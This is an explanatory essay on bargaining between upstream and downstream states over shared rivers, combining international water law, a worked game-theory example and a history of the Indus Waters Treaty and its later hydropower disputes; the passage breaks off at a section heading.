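# Upstream-downstream bargaining in transboundary river treaties

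## Upstream advantage and the basic bargain

A transboundary river is one that two or more states share, and lawyers call these states riparian states. *A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality* (Patel and Ramachandran, 2019) cites an estimate of 267 rivers and lakes that span political borders. Where a river crosses a border, the upstream state has an advantage because it can use, hold or pollute the water before it reaches the downstream state. Ethiopia is upstream of Egypt on the Nile, as India is of Pakistan on the Indus and China is of five countries on the Mekong.

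Governments have often used treaties to manage shared rivers. A treaty may divide the water by volume or by tributary, set the months in which a dam releases it, require the parties to share flow measurements, or put a price on any of these. After signing, the upstream state still has the same power over its neighbour's water, regardless of either state's wealth or army. That power is its positional advantage, and a downstream state has to offset it with money, a favour elsewhere, a threat, or an outsider's help. Some treaties have lasted for decades on such terms. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 survived several wars between India and Pakistan before India suspended it in April 2025.

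### What an upstream state can do

The most direct way an upstream state can use its position is to consume the water. Much of the water used for irrigation passes through crops into the air and never returns to the river, so a large new irrigation scheme upstream leaves less water downstream every year.

Dams work differently. Filling a new reservoir takes water out of the river once, over a season or several years, and after that the dam passes on roughly what comes in, less evaporation. Its lasting effect is on timing. A hydropower operator wants to release water when people need electricity, which may be midwinter. A farmer downstream wants it in the growing season, and the same annual volume in the wrong months can be close to useless, or can arrive as a flood. (Retiming can also do the neighbour good, by shaving off flood peaks or topping up the dry season, and then the upstream state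 has a service to sell.)

Upstream states can also harm their neighbours through pollution. Patel and Ramachandran represent the downstream state's costs as a U-shaped function of how much water arrives. When little arrives, the pollutants in it are concentrated and clean water is expensive to extract; when too much arrives, floods do the damage. Pollution from upstream raises these costs at every level of flow. An upstream government can also do harm by withholding information. Its gauges detect a flood or drought before it reaches the border, and if the government stops sharing the readings or its reservoir schedule, the downstream state has to plan without that information.

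Zeitoun and Warner (2006), in *Hydro-hegemony*, a study of power in river disputes, adopt Frey and Naff's earlier point that upstream actions tend to be faits accomplis. A dam is far harder to remove than to build.

How much an upstream state can control a river's flow depends first on its terrain. A country whose headwaters run through steep gorges may have little flat land to irrigate and no way to carry the water elsewhere. Without large reservoirs, it can disrupt the flow for days but cannot hold back a season's water, because the river fills the available storage and then continues across the border. Holding back high water also endangers the upstream state itself, because a full reservoir has no room for the next flood. In *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries*, Ambec and Ehlers (2006) account for such harm by assuming that each country has a satiation point, beyond which extra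 water does it more harm than good through flooding or higher sanitation costs.

The neighbour may also have means of its own. Zeitoun and Warner ask why Turkey could build a vast complex of dams on the Tigris and Euphrates when Ethiopia, just as well placed on the Nile, had built nothing comparable at the time, though it has since. Part of their answer is that a poor state that depends on donors has to follow the donors' rules, whereas Turkey was willing to drain its own treasury. States use force less often, but Zeitoun and Warner consider it very effective where it has been used. Fighting between Syria and Israel in 1951 and 1965 permanently stopped the disputed waterworks on the upper Jordan.

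### Rival claims to the water

In the 1890s Mexico complained that farmers in the United States were draining the Rio Grande before it reached the border. Judson Harmon, the US Attorney General, advised in 1895 that international law did not oblige the United States to leave Mexico any of the water. He reasoned that a nation's power inside its own territory is absolute except where it has consented to limits, and that a Mexican right to the flow would mean halting settlement across a large region and abandoning much of what settlers had already built. This claim is formally called absolute territorial sovereignty, but most people call it the Harmon doctrine.

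Harmon added that whether to help Mexico out of courtesy was a question of policy, not one for his department. The policy turned out to be more generous than the law he had described. In 1906 the United States signed a treaty promising Mexico 60,000 acre-feet a year (about 74 million cubic metres), while expressly denying that Mexico had any legal claim to it. McCaffrey (1996), in *The Harmon Doctrine One Hundred Years Later*, reviewed American conduct in this dispute and others and concluded that the United States never followed the doctrine in practice. That makes it doubtful that the doctrine was ever law, though upstream governments have still found it useful to argue.

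Downstream governments have the opposite doctrine, absolute territorial integrity (some economists write "unlimited"), which entitles a state to the full, unpolluted flow of the river from upstream. Taken literally, it would forbid an upstream state to irrigate a single field if its downstream neighbour objected. Van den Brink, Estévez-Fernández and colleagues (2011) point out in *Independence Axioms for Water Allocation* that water rising in the country furthest upstream then belongs to that country and to every country below it, so the claims exceed the water available. They also describe a principle under which the whole river belongs to all the riparian states in common, wherever the water enters it.

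International lawyers now start from the compromise in the *UN Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997). Under Article 5, the rule of equitable utilisation, each state must use the river in an equitable and reasonable manner and is entitled to a fair use of it. Article 6 lists factors that count towards fairness, including climate and hydrology, the population that depends on the river, existing and potential uses, and whether there are alternatives of comparable value, but it assigns them no weights. Article 7, the rule of no significant harm, requires states to take all appropriate measures to avoid significantly harming one another through their use of the river. If harm happens anyway, the state responsible must consult the victim, reduce the harm and, where appropriate, discuss compensation.

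The two rules could conflict. A country that has irrigated for a century will cite Article 7 and call any new dam upstream a harm, while the country that wants the dam will cite Article 5 and say that it is now its turn to use the water. McCaffrey, one of the lawyers who guided the drafting, reads the articles as working together in his introductory note for the United Nations, *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*. The injured state raises the harm, and the two states then look for a solution that is equitable to both. On this reading, a damaging project can sometimes go ahead if the builder compensates its neighbour.

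The convention also sets a timetable for new projects. A state planning works that could seriously affect a neighbour must notify it and hand over the technical data. The neighbour has six months to reply, and can have six more if the evaluation is especially difficult. If it objects, the two states negotiate, and it can ask for a further six-month pause. A downstream state can therefore delay construction by roughly a year and a half, but it cannot veto the project. Article 9 requires states to exchange readily available data regularly and to make their best efforts to supply more on request, though they may charge for the cost of collecting the additional data.

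The convention needed 35 ratifications and did not enter into force until August 2014. But McCaffrey argues that at least equitable utilisation, the prevention of significant harm and prior notification are widely regarded as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. Zeitoun and Warner are more sceptical, since nobody enforces the rules. They suspect that the principles can even work against weak upstream states such as Nepal, whose development has stalled above a much more powerful India.

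### A bargain over ten units

A small example shows how much money is at stake in the legal dispute. Suppose that ten units of water originate in an upstream state, U, and none in the downstream state, D. If U uses x units, its benefit is 10x − x²/2, and if D uses y units, its benefit is 14y − y²/2, both in millions of dollars a year. Both states have diminishing returns, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. D makes somewhat better use of water than U does, perhaps because its land is flatter and warmer.

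Without an agreement, U takes water until more would no longer benefit it, so it takes all ten units. U gets 100 − 50 = 50, and D gets nothing. These are the states' outside options, meaning what each gets if there is no agreement or if the agreement ends.

If U gives up one unit, its benefit falls from 50 to 49.5, a loss of half a million. The same unit is worth 13.5 in D's dry fields, so both can gain from a deal. Moving more water downstream raises the total benefit until the last unit is worth the same in both places. An extra unit is worth 10 − x to U and 14 − y to D. Setting these equal, with x + y = 10, gives x = 3 and y = 7. U's benefit is then 30 − 4.5 = 25.5 and D's is 98 − 24.5 = 73.5, for a total of 99, the highest that any division of the ten units can produce.

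U, however, has gone from 50 to 25.5, so it will not agree unless D pays it at least 24.5. D, which starts from zero, would pay up to 73.5. Any payment in between leaves neither country worse off than before. The range is wide because the gain from cooperating, 99 − 50 = 49, is large.

If the law instead gave D the whole flow, and D could enforce its ownership, D would use all ten units itself, for a benefit of 140 − 50 = 90, and U would get nothing. The best split would still be 3 units for U and 7 for D, since the fields have not changed, but U would now have to buy its three units. D would lose 90 − 73.5 = 16.5 by giving them up and U would gain 25.5, so U would pay D an amount between those two figures. An equitable-utilisation rule would set a starting point between these extremes. If it gave each state five units, the best split would again be the same, and D would pay U a modest amount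 for two more.

| Who is entitled to the water | U without a deal | D without a deal | Gain from a deal | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, all ten units | 50 | 0 | 49 | D pays U 24.5 to 73.5 |
| Five units each | 37.5 | 57.5 | 4 | D pays U 12 to 16 |
| D, all ten units | 0 | 90 | 9 | U pays D 16.5 to 25.5 |

This is an instance of the economist Ronald Coase's general argument that bargaining leads to the efficient use, whoever the owner is, when ownership is clear and nobody has private information. Patel and Ramachandran apply the argument to rivers. Ownership still determines who pays, and the sums are large. If the two states split the gain equally, U ends up with 74.5 when it owns the river and 4.5 when D does.

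The third row applies only if D can enforce its ownership of the water. A court may declare that the water is D's, but if U can take it anyway without consequence, U's outside option is still 50. The first row then still describes the bargain, and U's upstream position determines who pays.

The physical limits on U matter for the same reason. Suppose U has canals and reservoirs for only four units. Without a deal, U gets 32, the other six units run down to D, and D gets 66. The total of 98 is only one short of the best possible, and D need pay only 6.5 to 7.5 to bring U down to three units. If U then builds enough capacity to use all ten, the least it will accept rises from 6.5 to 24.5, although the best division of the water has not changed. A dam can therefore be worth building for U partly because it raises the payment U can demand. Tributaries that rise below the border strengthen D's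 position. With four units of its own from them, D would get 48 without any deal, and would lose much less if there were none.

### Dividing the gain

The analysis so far does not determine where between 24.5 and 73.5 the payment should fall. In *Sharing a river*, which much of the later economics of the subject builds on, Ambec and Sprumont (2002) proposed an answer by turning each of the two absolute doctrines into a limit.

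Under a principle drawn from the Harmon doctrine, no state or group of states should end up with less than it could achieve using the water it controls. These minimums are called the core lower bounds, after the core, which is economists' name for the set of agreements that no group could do better by leaving. In the example, U controls ten units, so it must get at least 50. D controls none, so its lower bound is zero. Together they must get the full 99.

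The aspiration upper bounds come from the principle of territorial integrity. They require that no state or group get more than it could achieve if the others were absent. Without U upstream, D would have all ten units and a benefit of 90, so D may not get more than 90. Without D, U would still have the same ten units, worth 50, because removing a downstream neighbour does not add to the water flowing through U's territory.

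So U must get at least 50 and at most 50. D gets what remains, 99 − 50 = 49, which is comfortably between its own floor and ceiling. The payment that produces this result is 24.5, the very bottom of the range. For longer rivers van den Brink and colleagues set out the general version. Number the states from the source down and let v₁, v₂ and so on stand for the most that the first state, the first two states, and so on could achieve with their own water. State i then receives vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁, the amount by which its arrival raises the total. This is the downstream incremental solution, and it is the only division that respects both sets of bounds. (The original paper assumed that more water is always better and that the first drop is infinitely valuable. The simple formulas for U and D break those conditions, but van den Brink and colleagues show that diminishing returns without sudden jumps are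 enough.)

As a standard of fairness, this looks odd from upstream, because U gives up seven tenths of its water and ends up exactly as well off as before, while D receives the whole gain. A government in U's position might ask why the ceiling should count, given that nobody can make it accept one. With the floor alone, any payment in the example's range will do, and Ambec and Sprumont (2001), in an earlier version of their work, had already shown that the core of such a river game is large. At the opposite end of the core is the upstream incremental solution, which credits each state with what it adds to the states below it, so that U gets 99 and D gets nothing. Choosing between the two ends requires a view about whose claim deserves respect, which the mathematics cannot provide. The downstream incremental solution depends on granting U its Harmon floor and then accepting D's idea of a ceiling.

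The floor can also be challenged. *Optimistic and Pessimistic Approaches for Cooperative Games* (Atay and Trudeau, 2024) uses best and worst cases instead of legal doctrines. The best case is usually what a group would get by choosing before everyone else, and the worst case is what it would get by choosing after them. The paper proves that when one party's use leaves less for others, any division that gives nobody more than its best case also gives nobody less than its worst. For U, the worst case would be whatever D left, possibly nothing. With only the ceilings of 50 and 90, U could receive anywhere from 9 to 50.

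A third state creates another problem. If U sells water to a buyer farther downstream, the country between them can take some as it flows past. Ambec and Ehlers show that cooperation among some states then also benefits states that have agreed to nothing. If the countries outside a group are expected to cooperate among themselves, there may be no division that every group would accept on rivers with more than three countries. Every group would still accept the downstream incremental solution if outsiders do not cooperate.

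### What the example assumes

The bargain between U and D rests on some generous assumptions. The first is that D can always pay, and that a million dollars is worth the same to both governments. In practice, a poor downstream state may not have 24.5 million a year to spare, and a richer one may find it politically impossible to pay for water that its citizens believe is already theirs. Money or goods that a state receives in return for accepting or keeping an agreement are called a side payment. A side payment can also be made in electricity, and Patel and Ramachandran suggest that an upstream polluter could pay its penalty in extra water.

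The model also assumes that each side knows what the water is worth to both. Patel and Ramachandran suggest that jointly run gauges could make the flow public, and they probably could, but gauges wouldn't reveal what a unit of water is worth to U's farmers. U has a strong incentive to exaggerate that value, and D to understate its own need. If U holds out for 80 because it believes D is bluffing, a deal worth a combined 49 a year falls through.

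Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that Ambec and Sprumont used, assumes that players can sign binding contracts, as van den Brink and colleagues note. No higher authority can enforce contracts between states. Suppose that D pays 40 in advance each year. U earns 65.5 a year by honouring the deal. If it takes the money and keeps all the water, it earns 90 that year, but D never pays again and U goes back to earning 50. Cheating gains U 24.5 once and loses it 15.5 in every later year, so a government that looks more than a year or two ahead will keep its word. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. With the "fair" payment of 24.5, U earns 50 a year by keeping the deal and 50 a year after breaking it, so it gains from cheating once and loses nothing later. The division that looks best on grounds of principle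 therefore gives the upstream state no reason to honour it, even before a drought changes the payoffs.

Negotiators have ways around these difficulties. One is issue linkage, tying a concession on the river to a concession on another river or on another subject, such as trade or a border. It helps a state that is short of cash but has something else its neighbour wants. It can also discourage cheating, since a state that breaks one promise puts the other at risk. Another is to bring in a third-party broker, an outside state or institution that proposes, funds or guarantees terms, or helps settle disputes. The World Bank played this role on the Indus. A broker with money can cover a payment that the downstream state cannot afford, and one with engineers can produce estimates that neither side would accept from the other.

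The last and least visible assumption is that U and D trade water only for money, and that neither can hurt the other outside the river. Zeitoun and Warner think that analyses of river disputes generally underrate such outside leverage. They use the term hydro-hegemony for control of a river basin by its most powerful state, which can be upstream, like Turkey on the Tigris and Euphrates, or downstream, like Egypt on the Nile. As they put it, in a line from Warner's earlier work, "upstreamers use water to get more power, downstreamers use power to get more water." They judge a state's hold on a basin by its power, its position on the river and its capacity to exploit the water, and give power the most weight.

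That can be added to the example, although Zeitoun and Warner do not use game theory. Suppose D can punish U for taking all the water, perhaps through an embargo or pressure on the banks that would finance U's dams. If the threat is believable and would reduce U's payoff by more than 24.5, U's outside option falls below 25.5, and U will accept three units without any payment from D. A threat that would reduce U's payoff by 10 only lowers the minimum payment U will accept to 14.5.

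Zeitoun and Warner go further, arguing that the hegemon can always secure a good outcome for itself. The Nile, the Jordan, and the Tigris and Euphrates are limited evidence for so broad a claim, because they chose these rivers for their obvious imbalance of power. They also treat that imbalance as fairly settled. In 2006 they listed Ethiopia among the countries whose Nile projects had stalled while Egypt went ahead with its own, but Ethiopia has since built a very large dam.

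## The Indus Waters Treaty, 1947 to 1960: dividing the rivers with outside money

Until August 1947, most of the Indus basin and the largest irrigation system in the world lay within British India. Partition, the division of British India into India and Pakistan, put an international border through the middle of the irrigation system. In Punjab province, the border followed the religious majorities of the districts and cut across rivers and canals. Cyril Radcliffe, the British lawyer who drew the border, asked whether the two countries might manage the water jointly, but neither side took up the idea.

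The Indus has five main tributaries, from west to east: the Jhelum, Chenab, Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. The immediate trouble arose over headworks on two of the eastern ones, at Madhopur on the Ravi and Ferozepur on the Sutlej. Headworks are the barrages and gates that turn river water into a canal. Both sites were now in Indian East Punjab, but much of the land they watered was in Pakistani West Punjab. The Upper Bari Doab Canal ran from Madhopur to Lahore, and the Dipalpur Canal from Ferozepur to fields in Pakistan. In December 1947 the chief engineers of the two Punjabs signed a standstill agreement, which kept the water flowing as before until 31 March 1948, the end of the winter crop.

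### The 1948 shut-off

On 1 April, the day after the agreement expired, East Punjab stopped the water in the Dipalpur Canal and in the main branches of the Upper Bari Doab Canal leading to Pakistan. The geographer Aloys Michel estimated that this affected 5.5 per cent of Pakistan's cropland for the coming summer season. The affected land included areas around Lahore, and the city itself relied on the canal. The *Pakistan Times* put the losses at 20 million rupees. The water came back after about five weeks.

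To get the water back, Pakistan signed an inter-dominion agreement in Delhi on 4 May 1948 (both countries were still dominions under the British crown). Pakistan would deposit money with India for the water, and East Punjab would reduce its deliveries gradually to give West Punjab time to find other sources. Pakistan's delegates also acknowledged that East Punjab was anxious to develop its own poorer land. The agreement did not settle who owned the water, but in practice it resembled the bargain in which the upstream state owns the river and the downstream state has to pay.

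The two countries remember the episode differently. Many Pakistanis call it a water blockade, and Pakistan's negotiators later claimed that they had signed under duress. Pakistan stopped paying and argued that its farmers had a right to the water they had always used. In India's version, West Punjab let the agreement lapse and had no claim to a renewal. A more mundane explanation is that the canal users had not paid their dues and East Punjab's officials shut off their water, as Indian provinces had always done to defaulters.

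The lawyers Salman Salman and Kishor Uprety found that West Punjab had made no move to renew the agreement, though they could not establish whether this was deliberate. They also found that East Punjab stopped the water without the central government's official knowledge. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, was reportedly furious. He wrote to the head of the East Punjab government that the stoppage would damage India's standing in the world, and that the water would have to flow again because such a stoppage could not normally happen short of war. He was more careful with Pakistan, and never conceded that India was obliged to supply the water.

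Both governments then began to build. Pakistan dug a channel around Ferozepur and started a canal along the border to bring Chenab water to the land that Madhopur had served. Students and villagers did some of the digging. These works improved Pakistan's outside option a little, but the big irrigation schemes farther south still needed the Sutlej. India pressed ahead with a high dam at Bhakra on the Sutlej and planned a long canal to carry Ravi and Beas water into the Rajasthan desert. Pakistan wanted the International Court of Justice to rule on the dispute, but India refused to let any outsider decide it.

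In 1949 India asked the World Bank to finance Bhakra, and Pakistan objected. India objected in turn when Pakistan wanted a loan for the Kotri barrage on the lower Indus. The Bank considered both projects sound but turned them down because of the water dispute.

### From joint development to division

David Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US agency that operates the dams of an entire river basin as one system. In 1951 he toured India and Pakistan for *Collier's* magazine, after briefings from American officials who hoped he might help to ease tensions. He thought the two countries were close to war over Kashmir, the mountain territory that both claimed, and that nobody could negotiate about it until tempers cooled. He thought water was a more promising subject, and proposed that the two countries develop and operate the whole basin together, with the World Bank bringing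 them to an agreement and helping to pay for the work. New dams could then give both countries more water.

Eugene Black, the Bank's president, took up the idea. He wrote to both prime ministers in September 1951, according to the Islamabad Policy Research Institute's *The Role of the World Bank* (2023). After Pakistan's Liaquat Ali Khan was assassinated, Black wrote again to Nehru and the new Pakistani prime minister, Khawaja Nazimuddin. In 1952 he met both and reported that they had a common understanding of how to proceed. The talks opened in Washington on 6 May 1952, according to the World Bank's history of its early mediations (2016).

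Black offered the Bank's good offices, meaning that it would bring the parties together and make suggestions but would not judge between them. This avoided India's objection to arbitration. Engineers would hold the talks and look for the best use of the water, leaving aside who had a right to it. Each side also undertook not to cut the other's existing supplies while the work went on. This mattered most to Pakistan, because only its supplies could be cut off by the other side.

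The engineers soon disagreed about the question Black had hoped to avoid. In 1953 each team produced its own plan for the basin. India's plan gave 29 million acre-feet of usable water a year to India and 90 million to Pakistan, while Pakistan's gave 15.5 million to India and 102.5 million to Pakistan. (A million acre-feet is about 1.23 cubic kilometres.) Pakistan argued from historic use that any canal that had received water before Partition should keep receiving it. N. D. Gulhati, who led the Indian team, pointed out that India had inherited only 5 million of the 26 million acres that the province's canals had watered in 1947. He argued that if the British had been free to use the rivers to irrigate desert that was now in Pakistan, India should be free to use them to irrigate its own deserts.

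In February 1954, the Bank gave up waiting for a joint plan and proposed its own. India would get the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. Pakistan would get the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, except for a small amount of water for Kashmir. Pakistan would also build canals to carry water from the western rivers to the fields that had depended on the eastern ones. The plan was much closer to India's position than to Pakistan's. India accepted the principle within weeks, while Pakistan threatened to walk out of the talks.

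The plan was worse engineering than Lilienthal's. Water that had run to Pakistan's eastern fields by gravity would go to India, and Pakistan would have to replace it with water from rivers far to the west. But the joint operation Lilienthal proposed would have required two hostile governments to agree every season on how much water to store and release, and either could have used those decisions against the other. Dividing the rivers required them to trust each other mainly during the years of construction.

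Negotiations over the next five years were mostly about cost. India was willing to pay for replacement canals, but further studies showed that canals would not be enough. The western rivers carry a huge flood in summer and comparatively little water at the beginning and end of the growing season, when Pakistan's crops also need it. In May 1956 the Bank accepted that Pakistan would need reservoirs, which are far more expensive. Pakistan presented a plan in 1958 with large dams on the Jhelum and the Indus. India objected to financing dams that would also generate electricity and irrigate new land in Pakistan, and proposed a cheaper scheme.

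Black broke the deadlock in 1959 by fixing India's contribution regardless of how much Pakistan spent on the works. The Bank would find friendly governments to cover most of the rest. Ayub Khan, the general who had seized power in Pakistan in 1958, presented the water talks as a technical matter above politics and could accept terms that an elected government might not have survived.

### The terms of the treaty

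Nehru, Ayub Khan and William Iliff, a vice-president of the World Bank, signed the Indus Waters Treaty in Karachi on 19 September 1960. It came into force in January 1961, retroactive to April 1960. The treaty gave India unrestricted use of the eastern rivers, which have a mean flow of about 33 million acre-feet a year, except for some minor Pakistani uses. It gave Pakistan the western rivers, which have a mean flow of about 135 million acre-feet.

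India is also upstream on the western rivers, however, and most of the treaty's detail concerns what it may do there. India must generally let the water flow, but it may supply households and use water in ways that do not consume it. It may continue to irrigate the land it already watered from these rivers in 1960, some 642,000 acres, and add up to 701,000 more. It may also build new reservoirs with a combined capacity of 3.6 million acre-feet, within separate limits for each river and purpose. That capacity is less than 3 per cent of the western rivers' annual flow, so the limit directly restricts the advantage India has from being upstream.

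The treaty lets India build run-of-river hydropower plants, which generate from the river's natural flow and store very little water. These plants still need some pondage, a small reserve for generating more power when demand is high. The treaty limits pondage to twice the amount a plant needs for its firm power, roughly the output it can sustain when the river is low. Gates low in the dam would allow an operator to empty the reservoir, so India may install them only where it needs them to clear sediment or for another technical purpose. They must be as small and as high up as sound and economical design allows. India must send Pakistan the design at least six months before starting work on the river, and Pakistan has three months to object.

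Pakistan could not give up the eastern rivers until it had built works to replace their water. The treaty therefore set a transition period of ten years, extendable to thirteen, during which India kept supplying Pakistan's canals in diminishing amounts. India also agreed to pay £62,060,000 in ten yearly instalments. It continued both the water deliveries and the payments through the war of 1965.

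A Permanent Indus Commission, with one commissioner from each country, manages the treaty's daily business. The commissioners meet at least once a year, inspect works on the rivers and exchange data, including daily river levels and canal withdrawals. They also handle disagreements first. If they cannot settle one, either can ask for a neutral expert, an engineer who decides questions on an agreed list, such as whether a power plant's design meets the treaty's limits. Other disputes go to the two governments and, if they fail to agree, to a seven-member court of arbitration. Each side picks two members, and the other three are neutral.

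The drafters took care that neither country could block the procedure by refusing to appoint anyone. If the two cannot agree on the neutral members, outsiders choose them. The possible choosers listed in the treaty include the UN Secretary-General, the president of the World Bank, the head of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Lord Chief Justice of England. The Bank signed the treaty only for specified purposes such as this and for handling the money, and did not promise to make either country comply.

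The treaty has no expiry date and no clause that allows one side to leave. India and Pakistan can change or end it only by ratifying another treaty for that purpose. This gave Pakistan a strong legal objection when India placed the treaty in "abeyance" in April 2025.

### The Indus Basin Development Fund

On the day of the signing, six Western governments, Pakistan and the Bank signed a second agreement that created a fund for Pakistan's works. India was not a party, although its payments went into the fund. The *Indus Basin Development Fund Agreement* (1962), published in the United Nations treaty series, lists each contributor's pledge. Converted into dollars of the time, the pledges totaled about 895 million.

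| Contributor | Form | US$ million, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Grant of 177, loan of up to 70, and 235 in Pakistani rupees | 482 |
| India | Fixed payment under the treaty | 174 |
| World Bank | Loan | 80 |
| United Kingdom | Grant | 58 |
| West Germany | Grant | 30 |
| Pakistan | Mostly in rupees | 29 |
| Canada | Grant | 23 |
| Australia | Grant | 16 |
| New Zealand | Grant | 3 |

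Planners put the direct cost of the works at $838 million, about half of it in foreign currency. India's payment would cover roughly a fifth of the total, and American pledges more than half. The plan included a dam on the Jhelum with 4.75 million acre-feet of usable storage and 300 megawatts of generating capacity, and another on the Indus with 4.2 million acre-feet. Eight new or enlarged canals would link the western rivers to the eastern fields, the largest carrying 22,000 cubic feet of water a second. The plan also included three barrages, about 2,500 wells to lower the water table, and drains for 2.5 million acres of land that was becoming waterlogged and salty.

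Much of this went well beyond replacing lost water. The project description includes substantial new irrigation, electricity and flood protection for West Pakistan. Pakistan was thus getting both compensation for the eastern rivers and a national development programme.

The donors controlled the money fairly tightly. The Bank, as administrator, released it only for approved goods and services, which Pakistan normally had to buy through international competition. Pakistan also had to give suitable priority to the replacement works. If Pakistan broke its undertakings, the Bank could suspend payments, and a majority of the parties would then decide whether to resume them.

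Pakistan also had a financial reason to finish on time. The Bank set aside part of each Indian instalment, up to about $27.6 million in all. If Pakistan asked to extend the transition, India would be compensated from this reserve for the extra time it had to deliver water. Pakistan received whatever was left.

The first cost estimates proved too low, so the parties signed a supplementary agreement in 1964. The Jhelum dam, at Mangla, was finished in 1967. The Indus dam, at Tarbela, needed a separate fund, which France and Italy joined under the *Tarbela Development Fund Agreement* (1968). It did not come into full use until the mid-1970s. Pakistan also completed the link canals, although the largest one started from Chashma on the Indus instead of the planned site at Kalabagh.

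### Why the upstream state signed

Pakistan's reasons for signing are fairly clear. According to the preamble to the United Nations text of the fund agreement, the promise of aid influenced its decision. India's motives are harder to establish. Firstpost's *Defanging the Hydro-Threat*, an Indian newspaper commentary, makes the critics' case that India was upstream, had "a functioning tap" and had no need to please its neighbour, yet let Pakistan have 81 per cent of the water and helped to pay for the arrangement.

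The percentage exaggerates what India gave up. India kept the eastern rivers, where it already controlled the flow. The western rivers run through the mountains of Kashmir, and high ranges separate them from the farmland of the Indian plains. India did give up the option of a tunnel it had considered to bring some Chenab water into the Ravi, and the chance to build big reservoirs in Kashmir later and use them as leverage. But in 1960 it could have used only a small part of those 135 million acre-feet. Like an upstream state with canals for only four of its ten units, it had little to lose by leaving most of the flow to its neighbour.

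India wanted the eastern rivers. The Bhakra dam and the Rajasthan canal depended on having their whole flow, and Nehru saw the new irrigation as a way to rebuild a province full of refugees. The government was so confident of getting the rivers that in 1955 it arranged to divide the Ravi and Beas among Indian states, with the larger part going to Rajasthan. Pakistan's claim to historic use threatened all of these projects until the treaty removed it in return for £62 million, which India would pay over ten years.

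This is close to the explanation in *Questioning the water wars rationale* (Alam 2002). Alam starts from the theory that countries will fight over water when it is scarce, when they compete to use it and when they are already enemies. India and Pakistan met all three conditions but negotiated instead. Alam argues, as in the earlier doctoral thesis *Water rationality* (1998), that cooperation was the more rational way for each country to secure its water over the long term. The dates fit this explanation well, since India accepted the division of the rivers in 1954, years before the donors had assembled their money.

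Finance partly explains why India needed Pakistan's consent when it could have built its dams and taken the eastern water anyway. The Bank had already refused to lend for Bhakra because of the dispute, and India ran desperately short of foreign currency in 1957 and 1958. In August 1958 the Bank convened a group of governments to keep India's development plan funded, and a year later India agreed to its fixed payment. Even if nobody made an explicit threat, India's reliance on this aid probably helped to settle the price. The 1958 aid cannot explain why India had accepted the division of the rivers four years earlier.

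Sinha (2025), in *Indus Waters Treaty*, describes the Bank as the architect of a deal that neither country could have achieved alone. The Bank's ideas and persistence were important, but its other mediations in the 1950s suggest that they were not enough. It failed to settle the oil dispute between Iran and Britain in 1951 and 1952. Black led talks on financing Egypt's High Dam on the Nile between 1954 and 1956, and these also failed, although he was offering a poor country money for a dam, as on the Indus. On the Indus, the Bank had found a division that gave India the rivers it could use and left Pakistan with enough water if someone paid to move it.

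Firstpost's own explanation is that the United States wanted a Cold War foothold in the region after China allied with the Soviet Union in 1950, and Pakistan was well placed to provide one. This is a good explanation of why Washington paid so much, since Pakistan was an American ally by the mid-1950s and governments rarely spend $482 million on another country's canals just to improve irrigation. It explains India's signature less convincingly, because India belonged to neither bloc and the fund's money went to its rival. The World Bank considers that Cold War politics influenced the Egyptian talks more than any of its other mediations, which would include the Indus, though it has an interest in presenting its work on the Indus as technical.

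Fear of war is the hardest explanation to test. War talk was common in Pakistan, and in 1953 the chief minister of its Punjab said that his people would rather fight than starve. But Salman and Uprety judge that a war over the canals would have been a mistake for Pakistan, since India held the strategic advantages there. The threat therefore gave India only a modest reason to concede anything. It may have had more effect on the outsiders. Lilienthal had warned of war from the start, and the donors cited regional peace as one reason for contributing. President Eisenhower called the treaty "one bright spot" in a depressing world (World Bank 2018).

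In his 1948 letter, Nehru expected India to look inhuman if East Punjab kept the gates shut, at a time when the country was seeking a place in the world as a new and principled power. He did not expect Pakistan to invade. India's outside option was therefore worse than its upstream position alone suggests. It could take the eastern rivers, but only by damaging its reputation and putting its foreign loans in doubt.

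In *Rivers Divided* (2017), the historian Daniel Haines gives another reason, which is that both governments were trying to establish authority over territories only a few years old, and controlling rivers was part of that. A treaty that gave each its own rivers suited them better than a joint plan under which foreign engineers would have had a say in every dam. Haines also argues that the settlement left important sources of tension unaddressed, including Kashmir. The negotiators had kept it out of the talks because they would have got nowhere otherwise. The link canals ended Pakistan's dependence on the gates at Madhopur and Ferozepur, but they made its farms more dependent on the western rivers, which pass through Indian-held Kashmir before reaching Pakistan.

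## The Indus treaty under strain: hydropower disputes, suspension and the 2026 ruling

The treaty gave Pakistan the water of the western rivers but let India use it upstream to generate electricity. As India planned larger plants in Kashmir, the two countries' engineers began to argue over design details such as the height of a gate, and Pakistan took those disputes to third parties in 2005, 2010 and 2016. India cited terrorism, rather than the dams, when it suspended the treaty in April 2025, but by then the two governments had spent years arguing over the plants and over who had the right to judge them.

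### Gates, silt and pondage

The bottom of a run-of-river plant's pool is dead storage, which keeps the water level high and is not normally used. The water above it is the pondage. An operator might let the pondage fill overnight and run it through the turbines in the evening, when demand for electricity rises. Over a week, the river downstream gets the same amount of water, but in pulses.

If the dam has no opening far below the pondage, India can control the pondage and little else. A gate deep in the dam also gives the operator control of the water above it. India could then empty much of the pool in a rush, and hold back the river for days while it refilled. Arbitrators who studied the question in 2025 concluded that the treaty's limits on low outlets, spillways and turbine intakes matter far more to Pakistan's safety than its limit on pondage, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's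 *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025). (The Permanent Court of Arbitration is an organisation in The Hague that serves as the arbitrators' secretariat. Newspapers often use its name for the arbitrators themselves.)

India wants deep gates so that it can flush silt from its reservoirs. Himalayan rivers carry enormous amounts of silt, which settles wherever a dam slows the water. Operators usually remove it by drawdown flushing, lowering the reservoir until the river runs fast enough to scour the bed. In 1978, to settle Pakistan's objections to the Salal plant on the Chenab, India agreed to install smaller spillway gates and permanently plug the low outlets. Without flushing, silt then filled most of the reservoir.

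Each country has a sound argument, and nobody can tell from the drawings how a future government would use a deep gate in a crisis.

### Baglihar and Kishenganga

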